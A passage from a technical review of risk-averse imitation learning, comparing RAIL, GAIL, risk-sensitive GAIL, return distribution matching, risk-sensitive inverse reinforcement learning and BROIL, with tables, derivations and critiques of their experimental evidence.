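| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 25 | 500 | 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 25 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Walker | 17 | 6 | 25 | 500 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 17 | 240 | 1,500 | 0.75 |

The experts were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained by reinforcement learning on the true rewards and then published. GAIL and RAIL had the same networks, numbers of demonstrations and iterations, and settings, apart from those of the CVaR term. Santara and colleagues ran each policy 50 times and measured the VaR and CVaR for the worst tenth of runs. They used the task's true cost, which neither algorithm uses in training. This is a fairer test than comparing discriminator costs, which RAIL could have reduced without making the robot fall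 over less often.

| Task | VaR: expert | VaR: GAIL | VaR: RAIL | CVaR: expert | CVaR: GAIL | CVaR: RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5.88 | 9.55 | 7.28 | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper | −3,755 | −1,758 | −3,746 | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,432 | −2,688 | −3,150 | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −5,403 | −5,314 | −5,404 | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −9,840 | −2,641 | −9,252 | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

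RAIL has a lower VaR and CVaR than GAIL on all five tasks, and lower is better for both measures. On Humanoid, GAIL's CVaR is 72% worse than the expert's, while RAIL's is 1% better. On Reacher and HalfCheetah, RAIL closes a little over half of the gap between GAIL and the expert.

On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, RAIL's CVaR is lower than the expert's. This is possible because the experts had some bad runs. Hopper's expert has a VaR of −3,755 but a CVaR of −2,675, so at least one of its worst runs went badly wrong. A learner that copies the expert's usual behaviour but not its rare failures would have a lower CVaR. GAIL's CVaR was also lower than the expert's on Walker, by about 1,000.

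On Reacher, 250 GAIL runs showed no heavy tail, yet RAIL still improved the CVaR from 13.25 to 9.41. Santara and colleagues explain that when costs are normally distributed, minimising the CVaR helps to reduce both the mean and the standard deviation. They conclude that RAIL is worth using whether or not GAIL has a heavy tail. But the result could also mean that the extra term made training work better and improved the whole distribution, including the tail. A table of mean costs would help to distinguish between these explanations. The paper shows the means only as learning curves, smoothed over 21 iterations, in which RAIL converges about as fast as GAIL. A two-page conference version from 2018, also titled *RAIL*, adds the claim that average performance does not suffer, again with curves and no table.

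### How much 50 runs can show

Each CVaR in the table is computed from only five runs, and on most of these tasks one fall can change a run's cost by thousands. On Walker, for example, the three VaRs are within 2% of each other, so the policies differ mainly in their five worst runs. RAIL's CVaR is 581 lower than GAIL's, or about 2,900 over five runs, and one robot staying upright for longer would account for that difference.

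The Humanoid figures look far more impressive, but they don't show how much less often RAIL failed than GAIL. By the paper's definition, the VaR of 50 runs is the cost of the sixth-worst run. GAIL's VaR of −2,641 means that at least six of its runs went badly. RAIL's VaR of −9,252 means that at most five did, and since the worst five average about −4,640, several of them must have. The table would look much the same if RAIL had failed five times and GAIL either six or 30. When a policy fails in roughly a tenth of its runs, a single extra failure can move the VaR for the worst tenth from the cost of a good run to that of a bad one.

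Hopper provides the best evidence. RAIL's VaR (−3,746) and CVaR (−3,728) are so close that none of its 50 runs can have had a cost above about −3,640, which means it had no bad runs. GAIL had at least six runs with a cost of −1,758 or higher. If six bad runs were distributed at random among the 100 runs of both policies, the probability that all six would be GAIL's is about 1 in 75. Luck in the evaluation is therefore unlikely to explain this gap.

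Luck in training is harder to rule out, because adversarial training can give quite different policies from one random seed to the next, and Santara and colleagues report no error bars or number of training runs. If they trained each method only once per task, the Hopper result compares two policies and is weak evidence about the algorithms. RAIL also had an advantage in tuning, since they chose $\lambda_{\mathrm{CVaR}}$ separately for each task after a coarse search, while GAIL kept its original settings. They don't say how they scored the candidates. If they used the true cost, RAIL benefited from information that an imitation learner would not normally have.

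### The dispute over the baseline and the tasks

Lacotte and colleagues used what appears to be the same GAIL code and did not find the poor tails that motivated RAIL. This is a serious objection, because RAIL can improve on GAIL's tails only to the extent that they are poor. However, the finding appears in a single sentence, and all their tables are for modified tasks, so there are no figures to compare with the original ones. An unlucky training run in the original experiments would explain the discrepancy, as would a difference in set-up.

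The MuJoCo tasks are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Apart from variation in where a run starts, all the randomness comes from the policy. In RAIL's experiments, the policy network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each part of the action, then draws the action from a normal distribution. A policy can therefore get a thinner tail by making its choices less random, without learning to avoid dangerous situations. So even if the five results are sound, they do not test whether a policy can learn to avoid danger in driving or surgery, where much of the risk comes from other people, the weather or the patient.

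In their own experiments, Lacotte and colleagues added noise to four tasks and trained each method with ten random seeds. Their corrected version of RAIL had a better average CVaR over the worst 30% of runs than GAIL on three of the four tasks, although the 95% confidence intervals were clearly separated only on Walker. This suggests that the CVaR term helps, but much less than in the original table.

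No one appears to have published a reply to these criticisms or independently replicated the original five-task results. The two-page conference version came out in July 2018, shortly before the criticisms, and reports the same gains as the original.

### Later use and remaining limits

Some later work has used RAIL as a baseline. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) compared it with GAIL and several other methods on a simulated robot that collects litter and should stay out of a grey border zone. With three demonstrations, GAIL collected 2.2 pieces on average and spent 3.7 of 100 steps in the grey zone, while RAIL collected 1.1 pieces and spent 2.2 steps there. On a version of Reacher with a region that might be harmful, RAIL spent slightly less time than GAIL both in that region (2.1 steps against 2.3) and at the target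 (4.6 against 5.1).

In both cases, RAIL's policy did a little less of everything, good and bad. The policy could have been more cautious, or it could have been weaker and moved around less. The differences are small compared with the spread between runs, and Javed and colleagues report averages and standard deviations, not CVaR. They also gave RAIL far fewer demonstrations than the 18 to 240 in the original experiments, which especially handicaps a method that learns from the tail. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether RAIL makes the worst runs better or worse.

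More data would not remove another limitation, which Lazzati and Metelli point out. RAIL produces memoryless (Markovian) policies, and the best policy for a CVaR objective generally also depends on the cost so far. Suppose the first leg of a trip has a delay of 0 or 10 minutes, with equal probability. After that, the driver chooses between a road with a certain delay of 3 minutes and one with a delay of 0 or 5, again with equal probability. The second road is better on average, but it is a gamble. Take the mean plus half the CVaR for the worst quarter of trips as the objective:

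| Policy | Mean delay | CVaR, worst quarter | Mean + ½ CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the certain road | 8 | 13 | 14.5 |
| Always the gamble | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Gamble only if the first leg had no delay | 7.75 | 13 | 14.25 |

The best policy takes the risky road when there is time to spare and the safe road when the trip is already late. A policy without memory cannot do this unless the state includes the delay so far, and choosing between the roads at random doesn't help. RAIL could in principle solve this by adding the running total of $R_D$ to the state, but the discriminator changes in every iteration, so the same history would have a different total each time.

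RAIL also has to run its unfinished policies to train them. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts this with learning from a fixed dataset. The CVaR term reduces the tail risk of the final policy but gives no guarantee about the many worse policies the algorithm tries during training. Santara and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training in a simulator with demonstrations from the real world, but did not test this approach.

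## Matching the demonstrator's attitude to risk

RAIL makes a learner cautious regardless of how cautious the expert is. Other methods aim to match the expert's level of caution, which suits a traffic simulator, where simulated drivers should take the risks that real drivers take. These methods hold the learner's CVaR to the expert's, copy the expert's whole distribution of outcomes, or infer the expert's risk preference.

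### Risk-sensitive GAIL

Lacotte and colleagues start from a problem with a limit. Let $C^\pi$ be the total cost of a run under policy $\pi$. The learner should solve

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[C^\pi] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_q(C^\pi) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_q(C^{\pi_E}).$$

The usual way to handle such a limit is to turn it into a penalty whose weight $\lambda$, a Lagrange multiplier, can grow:

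$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[C^\pi] - \mathbb{E}[C^{\pi_E}] + \lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C^\pi) - \mathrm{CVaR}_q(C^{\pi_E})\big).$$

If the learner breaks the limit, the last bracket is positive, and increasing $\lambda$ makes the objective arbitrarily bad. If the learner respects the limit, the maximum is at $\lambda=0$ and only the mean cost matters. The expert's mean cost is a constant here, but it matters once the cost function is unknown.

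An imitation learner doesn't know the cost function, so Lacotte and colleagues take the worst case over all cost functions $f$, as inverse reinforcement learning does. They also change the order of the optimisation, so that $\lambda$ comes first:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\min_\pi\max_f\; \mathbb{E}[C_f^\pi] - \mathbb{E}[C_f^{\pi_E}] + \lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C_f^\pi) - \mathrm{CVaR}_q(C_f^{\pi_E})\big).$$

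The objective's remaining terms are GAIL's entropy term and a penalty on extreme cost functions. In practice, Lacotte and colleagues try a few fixed values of $\lambda$ rather than adjusting it during training, so the algorithm doesn't enforce the original limit exactly.

For a fixed $\lambda$, the learner's part of the objective is its mean cost plus $\lambda$ times its CVaR. In the adversarial interpretation, CVaR is the mean cost under the worst reweighting of the trajectories by factors of up to $1/q$. The mean plus $\lambda$ times the CVaR, divided by $1+\lambda$, has the same form, except that the adversary's factors are now

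$$\xi = \frac{1+\lambda\zeta}{1+\lambda},\qquad 0\le\zeta\le\frac1q,$$

where $\zeta$ must average one over the trajectories. With $q=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the adversary can multiply a trajectory's probability by anything between 0.67 and 1.78.

Each such reweighting changes how often the state-action pairs occur on average, and so gives a reweighted occupancy measure. Let $\mathcal{D}_\pi$ be the set of all the reweighted occupancy measures of a policy $\pi$. The learner's risk under a cost function $f$ is then a maximum over $\mathcal{D}_\pi$, and subtracting the expert's maximum is the same as adding a minimum. The difference between the two is therefore

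$$(1+\lambda)\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}_\pi}\;\min_{d'\in\mathcal{D}_{\pi_E}}\;\sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\big)f(s,a).$$

With a suitable penalty on $f$, maximising over cost functions turns the sum into the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $d$ and $d'$, as in GAIL. Risk-sensitive GAIL compares two sets of occupancy measures, rather than two single measures. Ignoring the entropy term, its objective is lowest when every reweighting of the learner's runs has the same occupancy measure as some reweighting of the expert's. With $\lambda=0$, each set has one member and the method reduces to GAIL.

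Lacotte and colleagues call this matching, but the condition only requires the learner's set to lie inside the expert's, not to fill it. Suppose an expert drives half of all trips entirely in the left lane and the other half entirely in the right lane, while a learner changes lanes halfway through every trip. Ignoring discounting, each of the learner's trips has the expert's average occupancy measure, which belongs to the expert's set. The learner's costs vary less than the expert's, and the objective doesn't penalize this. Like the original limit, the objective therefore only requires the learner's risk to be no worse than the expert's.

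### One term apart from RAIL

Written with a discriminator, the objective for a fixed $\lambda$ is

$$\min_\pi\max_D\; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)] + \lambda\Big\{\mathrm{CVaR}_q^{\pi}\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t\log D\Big) - \mathrm{CVaR}_q^{\pi_E}\Big(-\sum_t\gamma^t\log(1-D)\Big)\Big\}.$$

The superscript on each CVaR shows whose runs it covers. Removing the expert's CVaR gives RAIL's objective with $c=\log D$. Risk-sensitive GAIL thus compares the learner's risk with the expert's risk, while RAIL compares it with the expert's average behaviour.

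The extra term acts on the discriminator by giving more weight to the expert's least typical runs, because $-\log(1-D)$ is large for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the learner's. In the earlier example, the expert brakes hard in one run in ten, with $q=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. RAIL's best policy roughly halves that rate, because only the learner's hard-braking runs have extra weight. In risk-sensitive GAIL, the expert's hard-braking runs have the same extra weight, so the discriminator would gain nothing overall by classifying hard braking as learner behaviour, and the best policy brakes hard in exactly one run in ten.

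Training works much as in RAIL, but the algorithm re-estimates the VaR thresholds of both learner and expert from their trajectories in each iteration. The thresholds therefore cannot lag far behind the costs, as RAIL's $\nu$ might. Lacotte and colleagues also derive a version that uses the Wasserstein distance and replaces the classifier with a smooth cost function.

### Tests on four noisy tasks

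Lacotte and colleagues tested both the method and their corrected version of RAIL on the same four noisy tasks. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. They made pushing left risky by multiplying the force, with probability 0.2, by a random whole number from 0 to 8. In Pendulum, they amplified the chosen torque by a random factor with the same probability. In Hopper and Walker, they added noise to the costs.

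The experts for CartPole and Pendulum were policies trained to have a low CVaR. Those for Hopper and Walker came from ordinary reinforcement learning on the noise-free tasks, so they had no aversion to risk for a learner to copy. After training, Lacotte and colleagues ran each algorithm for another 100 iterations, tested each of the 100 resulting policies on 300 runs, and averaged the results. They repeated this with ten random seeds. The table gives the CVaR for the worst 30% of runs with 95% confidence intervals, where lower is better:

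| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

Risk-sensitive GAIL had the best average on every task, but its interval did not overlap RAIL's only on CartPole. On Pendulum, RAIL did no better than GAIL on CVaR and clearly worse on mean cost (1,150 against 907). No method came close to the expert on Pendulum, and a random policy's CVaR was 1,812, so these results compare policies that had barely learned the task.

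It is unsurprising that RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL nearly tie on Hopper and Walker, because Lacotte and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05 on these tasks. A run in the worst 30% therefore has only 1.17 times the weight of any other run, compared with 2.67 times on CartPole and Pendulum, so the two objectives are almost the same. On Hopper, RAIL did slightly better than risk-sensitive GAIL on the mean plus $\lambda$ times the CVaR, the quantity risk-sensitive GAIL is meant to minimise.

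The gains look clearer when Lacotte and colleagues average only the best ten of the last 100 policies. On Walker, for example, risk-sensitive GAIL reaches −6,451 ± 129 and RAIL −6,172 ± 136. But they chose the ten best by the true cost, separately for each measure, which an imitation learner could not do. On CartPole, this selection improves GAIL's CVaR from −109 to −258, but risk-sensitive GAIL's only from −208 to −278. Much of GAIL's deficit on this task therefore comes from policies that fluctuate between iterations, and part of risk-sensitive GAIL's advantage is steadier training.

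Lacotte and colleagues tested the Wasserstein version only on CartPole, where it did worse than the version with a classifier and had a CVaR of −59 ± 27, compared with −30 ± 14 for a Wasserstein version of GAIL. They suspect that their small networks could not represent enough cost functions once they had clipped the weights to keep the functions smooth.

These experiments measure how well the learner does in its worst runs, which is not quite the same as whether it is as cautious as its expert. Testing whether their caution matches would require both a cautious and a daring expert on the same task, but each task here has only one expert.

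### Copying the whole distribution

Lazzati and Metelli make two objections to this line of work. The CVaR at one level is a narrow slice of the distribution of outcomes, so matching it copies the expert's attitude only weakly. And risk-sensitive GAIL, like RAIL, produces Markovian policies, which cannot reproduce some attitudes at all. In *return distribution matching*, their alternative, the learner minimises the Wasserstein distance between its own distribution of total cost and the expert's:

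$$\min_\pi\; W\big(C^\pi, C^{\pi_E}\big).$$

For total costs, this distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, or the average amount by which costs would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the means differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For runs of $H$ steps that each cost between 0 and 1, the variances differ by at most $4H\varepsilon$. If the distance is small, the CVaRs are also close at every level $q$, though the bound is looser for small $q$.

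The choice of distance affects how many demonstrations are needed. Total variation, a stricter measure than the Wasserstein distance, compares the probability of each exact total. Lazzati and Metelli construct a problem in which each combination of state, action and time step has a cost equal to a different power of ten, so every trajectory has a unique total. Matching the probabilities of exact totals then requires matching the probability of every trajectory. With $S$ states and $H$ time steps, even $(S-1)^{H-1}-1$ demonstrations are not enough, which is about 3.5 billion for ten states and eleven steps. The Wasserstein distance avoids the problem because it treats nearly equal totals as nearly the same.

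### Why memoryless policies fail, and what to remember

In the earlier two-step problem, the expert offsets a random first cost, so every run has a total cost of 1. A memoryless copy that picks the costly action with probability $p$ has a total cost of 0 in a fraction $(1-p)/2$ of runs, 1 in half of them, and 2 in a fraction $p/2$. Half of its runs are off by 1 whatever $p$ is, so no Markovian policy can bring the Wasserstein distance below one half (Lazzati and Metelli, Proposition 3.2).

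A policy that could use the whole history would solve the problem, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Lazzati and Metelli prove that remembering a single number, the total cost so far, is enough. Let $G_h$ be the cost accumulated before step $h$. The policy takes each action with the expert's average frequency in the same state, at the same step, after the same accumulated cost:

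$$\pi(a\,|\,s,g,h) = P_{\pi_E}\big(a_h=a \,\big|\, s_h=s,\; G_h=g\big).$$

The learner and the expert start with the same joint distribution of state and accumulated cost. If they share this distribution at any step, then by construction they also share the joint distribution of state, accumulated cost and action. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the step's cost is added to the running total, so the joint distributions of state and accumulated cost also match at the next step. They therefore match at every step, and the learner's final total has exactly the same distribution as the expert's. In the two-step problem, the policy receives the total so far, which is 0 or 1, and chooses the action that brings it to 1.

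The number of possible totals can itself be exponential, as in the construction with powers of ten. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round every step's cost to a multiple of $\theta$. The policy then needs to distinguish only about $H/\theta$ totals, and the rounding adds at most $H\theta$ to the distance. With five steps and $\theta=0.05$, there are about 100 totals and the added distance is at most 0.25.

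### Two algorithms and their guarantees

RS-BC (risk-sensitive behaviour cloning) estimates this policy by counting how often the expert took each action for each combination of state, step and rounded total cost so far, then using those frequencies as action probabilities. If a combination never occurs in the data, the policy picks an action at random. RS-BC is behavioural cloning with the running total added to the state, so it needs no simulator, but it needs the cost function to compute the total.

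RS-KT (risk-sensitive imitation with known transitions) also needs the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. It uses the demonstrations only to estimate the expert's distribution of total costs, by tallying the total for each demonstration. It then solves a linear program to find the policy whose distribution is closest to that estimate.

The table shows how many demonstrations suffice for a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $A$ is the number of actions. It omits constant factors and, except for RS-KT, further logarithmic factors. For comparison, the last row gives the best known bound for matching only the expert's mean.

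| Method | What it must know | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | costs | $SH^6\,(A+\log\frac1\delta)\log\frac1\delta\,/\,\varepsilon^3$ |
| RS-KT | costs and transitions | $H^2\log\frac1\delta\,/\,\varepsilon^2$ |
| Matching under every cost function | transitions | $SAH^3\log\frac1\delta\,/\,\varepsilon^2$ |
| Matching the mean only | neither | $SAH^3\log\frac1\delta\,/\,\varepsilon^2$ |

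RS-BC may need eight times as many demonstrations to halve the error, and RS-KT four times as many. RS-KT's bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, because a distribution of totals is no harder to estimate in a large environment than in a small one.

RS-KT is efficient, but it matches the expert's total costs rather than behaviour, so it can choose a quite different route if the costs come out the same. If the known cost function leaves out damage to other people's property, the expert's care to avoid such damage does not influence RS-KT's policy. RS-BC copies the expert's action frequencies, so it preserves more of the expert's unstated concerns.

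The third row of the table covers the usual case, where the cost function is unknown and the learner must match the expert's distribution under every possible cost function at once. The number of demonstrations needed stays manageable, but the result assumes that the learner can solve an optimisation problem over all history-dependent policies, and Lazzati and Metelli leave open whether this can be done efficiently.

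They tested the algorithms on sets of 50 randomly generated problems with random experts. The comparison methods were behavioural cloning and MIMIC-MD, an earlier imitation method that uses known transitions. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the expert for problems with two states, two actions and five steps:

| Expert | Rounding $\theta$ | Demonstrations | Cloning | MIMIC-MD | RS-BC | RS-KT |
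|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 0.05 | 20 | 0.099 | 0.127 | 0.081 | 0.095 |
| With memory | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| With memory | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.106 |
| Memoryless | 0.05 | 20 | 0.085 | 0.132 | 0.102 | 0.118 |
| Memoryless | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

When the expert has memory, the memoryless methods stop improving at 0.068, as the theory predicts, while the new methods keep getting closer to the expert. Coarse rounding spoils RS-KT's results but hurts RS-BC much less. Plain cloning is best when the expert is memoryless, because tracking the running total only divides the same data among more cases.

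With 300 states, five actions and an expert with memory, RS-BC's error hardly fell, from 0.169 with 20 demonstrations to 0.166 with 10,000. Cloning hardly improved either. Lazzati and Metelli did not run RS-KT on these problems because the linear program would have been slow to solve. They measured only the error in its estimate of the expert's distribution. That error fell to 0.008, and they argued that the policy's error would be at most twice as large.

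All of this concerns small problems with finitely many states, and the experiments include no human demonstrators. Lazzati and Metelli did not run RAIL or risk-sensitive GAIL, so we don't know how much a running total would improve on them in practice.

### Inferring the expert's risk preference

Copying a distribution of outcomes gives little guidance once conditions change. For example, a driver's record on quiet roads does not show how they would behave behind an erratic lorry. Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the risk preference behind the demonstrator's behaviour and use it to predict actions in new situations. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version for a broad class of risk preferences. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*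 (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended it to longer planning horizons and tested it on a more realistic driving task.

Both assume that the expert minimises some coherent risk measure. By a standard theorem, every such measure is the highest mean cost over a set of probability distributions, called the *risk envelope*, so inferring the expert's preference means finding this set. A risk-neutral person's envelope contains only the true distribution. The envelope for CVaR contains every distribution that multiplies the true probabilities by at most $1/q$, and the envelope for someone who considers only the worst case contains all distributions.

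Suppose a driver follows a car that brakes with probability 0.3. The ideal gap is six car lengths if the car ahead brakes and two if it doesn't, and the cost is the squared difference between the actual and ideal gaps. If the braking probability were $v$, a gap of $2+4v$ would minimize the mean cost, which gives 3.2 for the true probability. A driver who keeps a gap of 3.6 acts as if $v$ were 0.4. The envelope cannot contain a higher braking probability, because the driver would then keep a longer gap.

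The algorithm applies this reasoning to any finite number of outcomes. Its candidate envelope starts as the set of all distributions. For each demonstration, a linear program finds the highest mean cost among the distributions under which no small change of action would lower the mean cost. The algorithm then removes every distribution with a higher mean cost from the candidate envelope. The remaining set always contains the true envelope, but with little data it is too large, so the method overestimates the expert's caution. In a synthetic test with three outcomes, about 20 demonstrations were enough to estimate the envelope closely. Singh and colleagues also prove that, for strictly convex costs and unlimited demonstrations that cover the states densely, the predicted actions match the expert's exactly.

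If the costs are also unknown, Singh and colleagues model them as a weighted sum of hand-picked features, such as distance and jerk, and infer the weights along with the envelope. The exact approach becomes intractable for plans that extend several events ahead, so they restrict the envelope to shapes with a few fixed directions and fit it by maximum likelihood, assuming that people choose less risky plans exponentially more often. This version no longer guarantees that the estimated envelope contains the true one.

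### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested their method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants had to follow a car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. After a minute of practice, one minute of driving served as training data and another as the test.

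The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader better than a risk-neutral model for all ten people, by 2.6% to 22% and by about 11% on average. The improvement was largest for a cautious driver who stayed about six car lengths back. It was small for a driver who stayed about three car lengths back, whose inferred envelope was close to the true probabilities. When the cautious driver came close to the leader, the model assigned a probability of about 0.89 to the braking that followed. Its worst errors for this driver came when the cars were far apart and little was at stake.

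Singh and colleagues argue that different costs could not explain the same behaviour without a risk measure. For the cautious driver, the inferred cost weights were nearly the same in the risk-neutral and risk-sensitive models, yet the risk-sensitive model predicted much better. This shows that the chosen features were not enough for a risk-neutral model, but other features might have been, such as a steeper cost for short gaps.

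A harder problem is that the envelope reflects both the driver's attitude to risk and the driver's beliefs about probability. The cautious driver's envelope gave the leader's braking a probability between about 0.5 and 0.85, far above the true 0.3. That could reflect a dislike of collisions or a mistaken estimate after a minute of practice. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also assumes that the expert knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, yet it treats the envelope as the expert's risk preference. Another participant's envelope gave the leader's braking a very low probability and left the probability of acceleration imprecise. Singh and colleagues call this driver averse to ambiguity, but the envelope is hard to reconcile with the driver's frequent precautionary braking.

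In the following-distance example, at least three kinds of driver keep a gap of 3.6 car lengths. One knows that the leader brakes with probability 0.3 and minimises the CVaR over the worst 75% of outcomes. Another is risk-neutral but believes that the probability is 0.4. A third is risk-neutral and knows that the probability is 0.3, but considers a gap of 7.3 car lengths ideal when the leader brakes. Demonstrations in many different situations can help to tell these drivers apart, but only to the extent that the assumed features are right.

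*Gradient-based inverse risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* (2017) takes its models of risk from behavioural psychology and economics instead. It demonstrates its method on a small grid world and a model of passengers' ride-sharing decisions that used a company's prices and travel times.

### Inferring random rewards

An expert's caution is also evidence about which rewards are unreliable. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution of rewards for each state and action. They look for rewards under which the expert's return falls below any given threshold no more often than the learner's does. The user has to choose a risk measure, by default the CVaR for the worst 5% of returns, because the method does not infer the expert's attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues leave learning the measure from demonstrations to future work.

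In a grid world with two goals, one of which had a random reward, a risk-averse expert chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method identified both goals as rewarding and the right-hand goal's reward as variable. However, an expert might also avoid a goal because its average reward is lower. The method favours variability as the explanation because it assumes that the expert is risk-averse. Wu and colleagues do not claim that demonstrations determine the rewards uniquely.

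In the next experiment, the method learned from ten demonstrations by risk-averse experts on simulated robots, with random penalties for running too fast or leaning too far. On HalfCheetah, its average return was 3,469, compared with 2,828 for cloning and 3,540 for the expert (higher is better).

A further test on HalfCheetah shows what happens when the assumed attitude is wrong:

| Assumed attitude | Average return |
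|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 5% | 3,540 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 3,384 |
| CVaR, worst 90% (almost neutral) | 2,851 |
| Moderately risk-seeking | 1,755 |
| Strongly risk-seeking | 445 |

The top figure equals the expert's score in the main comparison, not the method's, so one of the two tables probably contains an error. Assuming a moderately wrong level of caution did little harm, but assuming a risk-seeking demonstrator ruined the policy, and that loss is far too large for the error to matter.

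### Reckless and lucky experts

Whether a learner should copy its expert's attitude to risk depends on what the learner is for. Simulated traffic needs some reckless drivers, or a self-driving car tested in it will look safer than it is. But a learner that drives a real car should not copy a tailgater's attitude to risk.

Return distribution matching is a poor choice for such a car, because a learner that crashes less often than its expert matches the expert's return distribution less closely. Risk-sensitive GAIL allows the learner's outcomes to vary less than the expert's, but a limit set by a reckless expert's CVaR is easy to meet. Like RAIL, it also gives the learner no reason to drop a dangerous habit that the expert shows regularly.

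Demonstrations can also make a reckless expert look safe. If a manoeuvre causes a crash once in 100 trips, there is a 37% chance that 100 recorded trips contain no crash. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a small test problem of this kind, in which the demonstrator takes a risky action twice and by luck never enters a state it cannot leave. The learner's cost measures the difference between the state-action frequencies of its own run and the demonstrator's. The learner can copy the demonstrator in all three states and risk getting stuck, or copy only the behaviour in the two less risky states. Copying the demonstrator faithfully can therefore be riskier, even when the only cost is failing to resemble the demonstrator.

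Lacotte and colleagues suggest, as future work, a learner that is deliberately more cautious than its expert. Inverse reinforcement learning offers a natural way to build one, by keeping the inferred costs, which describe what the expert wants, and replacing the risk envelope with a more cautious one. This works only if the inference has correctly identified whether the expert's recklessness comes from the costs or the risk envelope.

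Suppose a reckless driver in the earlier example keeps a gap of only 2.4 car lengths. The envelopes that Singh and colleagues use range from risk neutrality to worst-case caution, so they cannot represent a taste for risk directly. Their method must instead explain the recklessness either as a belief that the leader brakes with probability 0.1 or as a cost function in which the ideal gap is 3.3 car lengths when the leader brakes. If the method infers the belief, correcting the probability gives a gap of 3.2. If it infers the cost function, even a learner that prepares for the worst case keeps a gap of only 2.7.

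## Uncertainty about what the demonstrator wanted

Most demonstrations are ambiguous, like the reckless driver's short gap, because many cost functions make the same behaviour optimal. A learner that picks one of them can be badly wrong in situations that no demonstration covers. A learner can instead keep all the plausible cost functions, give each a probability, and choose a policy that does tolerably well under most of them. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) developed such a method, BROIL, in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*.

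### Bad luck and mistaken costs

Suppose a delivery robot can take a detour with a penalty of 6 or a shortcut across a tile that the demonstrator never crossed. The learner assigns probability 0.9 to the tile having no penalty and 0.1 to it having a penalty of 50.

| Route | Mean cost | CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 5 | 50 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 |

The shortcut has the better mean, but the detour has the better CVaR. The numbers for a single trip would be the same if the learner were certain that each crossing of the tile had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a fall, with a penalty of 50.

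The two cases differ over many trips. If falls are random, they nearly average out over 1,000 trips. The shortcut's mean cost is 5 per trip, and even the unluckiest tenth of 1,000-trip series average only about 5.8, so the shortcut is better on both measures. But if the tile has a fixed, unknown cost, there is still a 10% chance that the shortcut costs 50 on every trip. The robot would not discover this from experience, because an imitation learner receives no cost signal.

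RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL address the risk of bad outcomes due to chance (*aleatoric* risk), whereas BROIL addresses the risk of being wrong about the cost function (*epistemic* risk). Unlike risk-sensitive GAIL, BROIL is not designed to match the expert's caution.

### A probability for every cost function

BROIL starts from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns each cost function $c$ a probability given the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$:

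$$P(c\,|\,\mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{e^{-\beta Q_c(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{-\beta Q_c(s,b)}}.$$

Here $P(c)$ is the *prior*, the probability of $c$ before any demonstrations, and the result is the *posterior*. $Q_c(s,a)$ is the lowest expected total cost achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if $c$ is the true cost function. The formula assumes that the expert usually chooses actions with low $Q_c$. The expert acts at random when $\beta=0$ and almost never errs when $\beta$ is large. A demonstration that starts far from the tile is about equally probable whether the tile costs 0 or 50, so it barely changes the probability of either cost.

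Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under cost function $c$. BROIL solves

$$\min_\pi\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[J_c(\pi)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q\big[J_c(\pi)\big],$$

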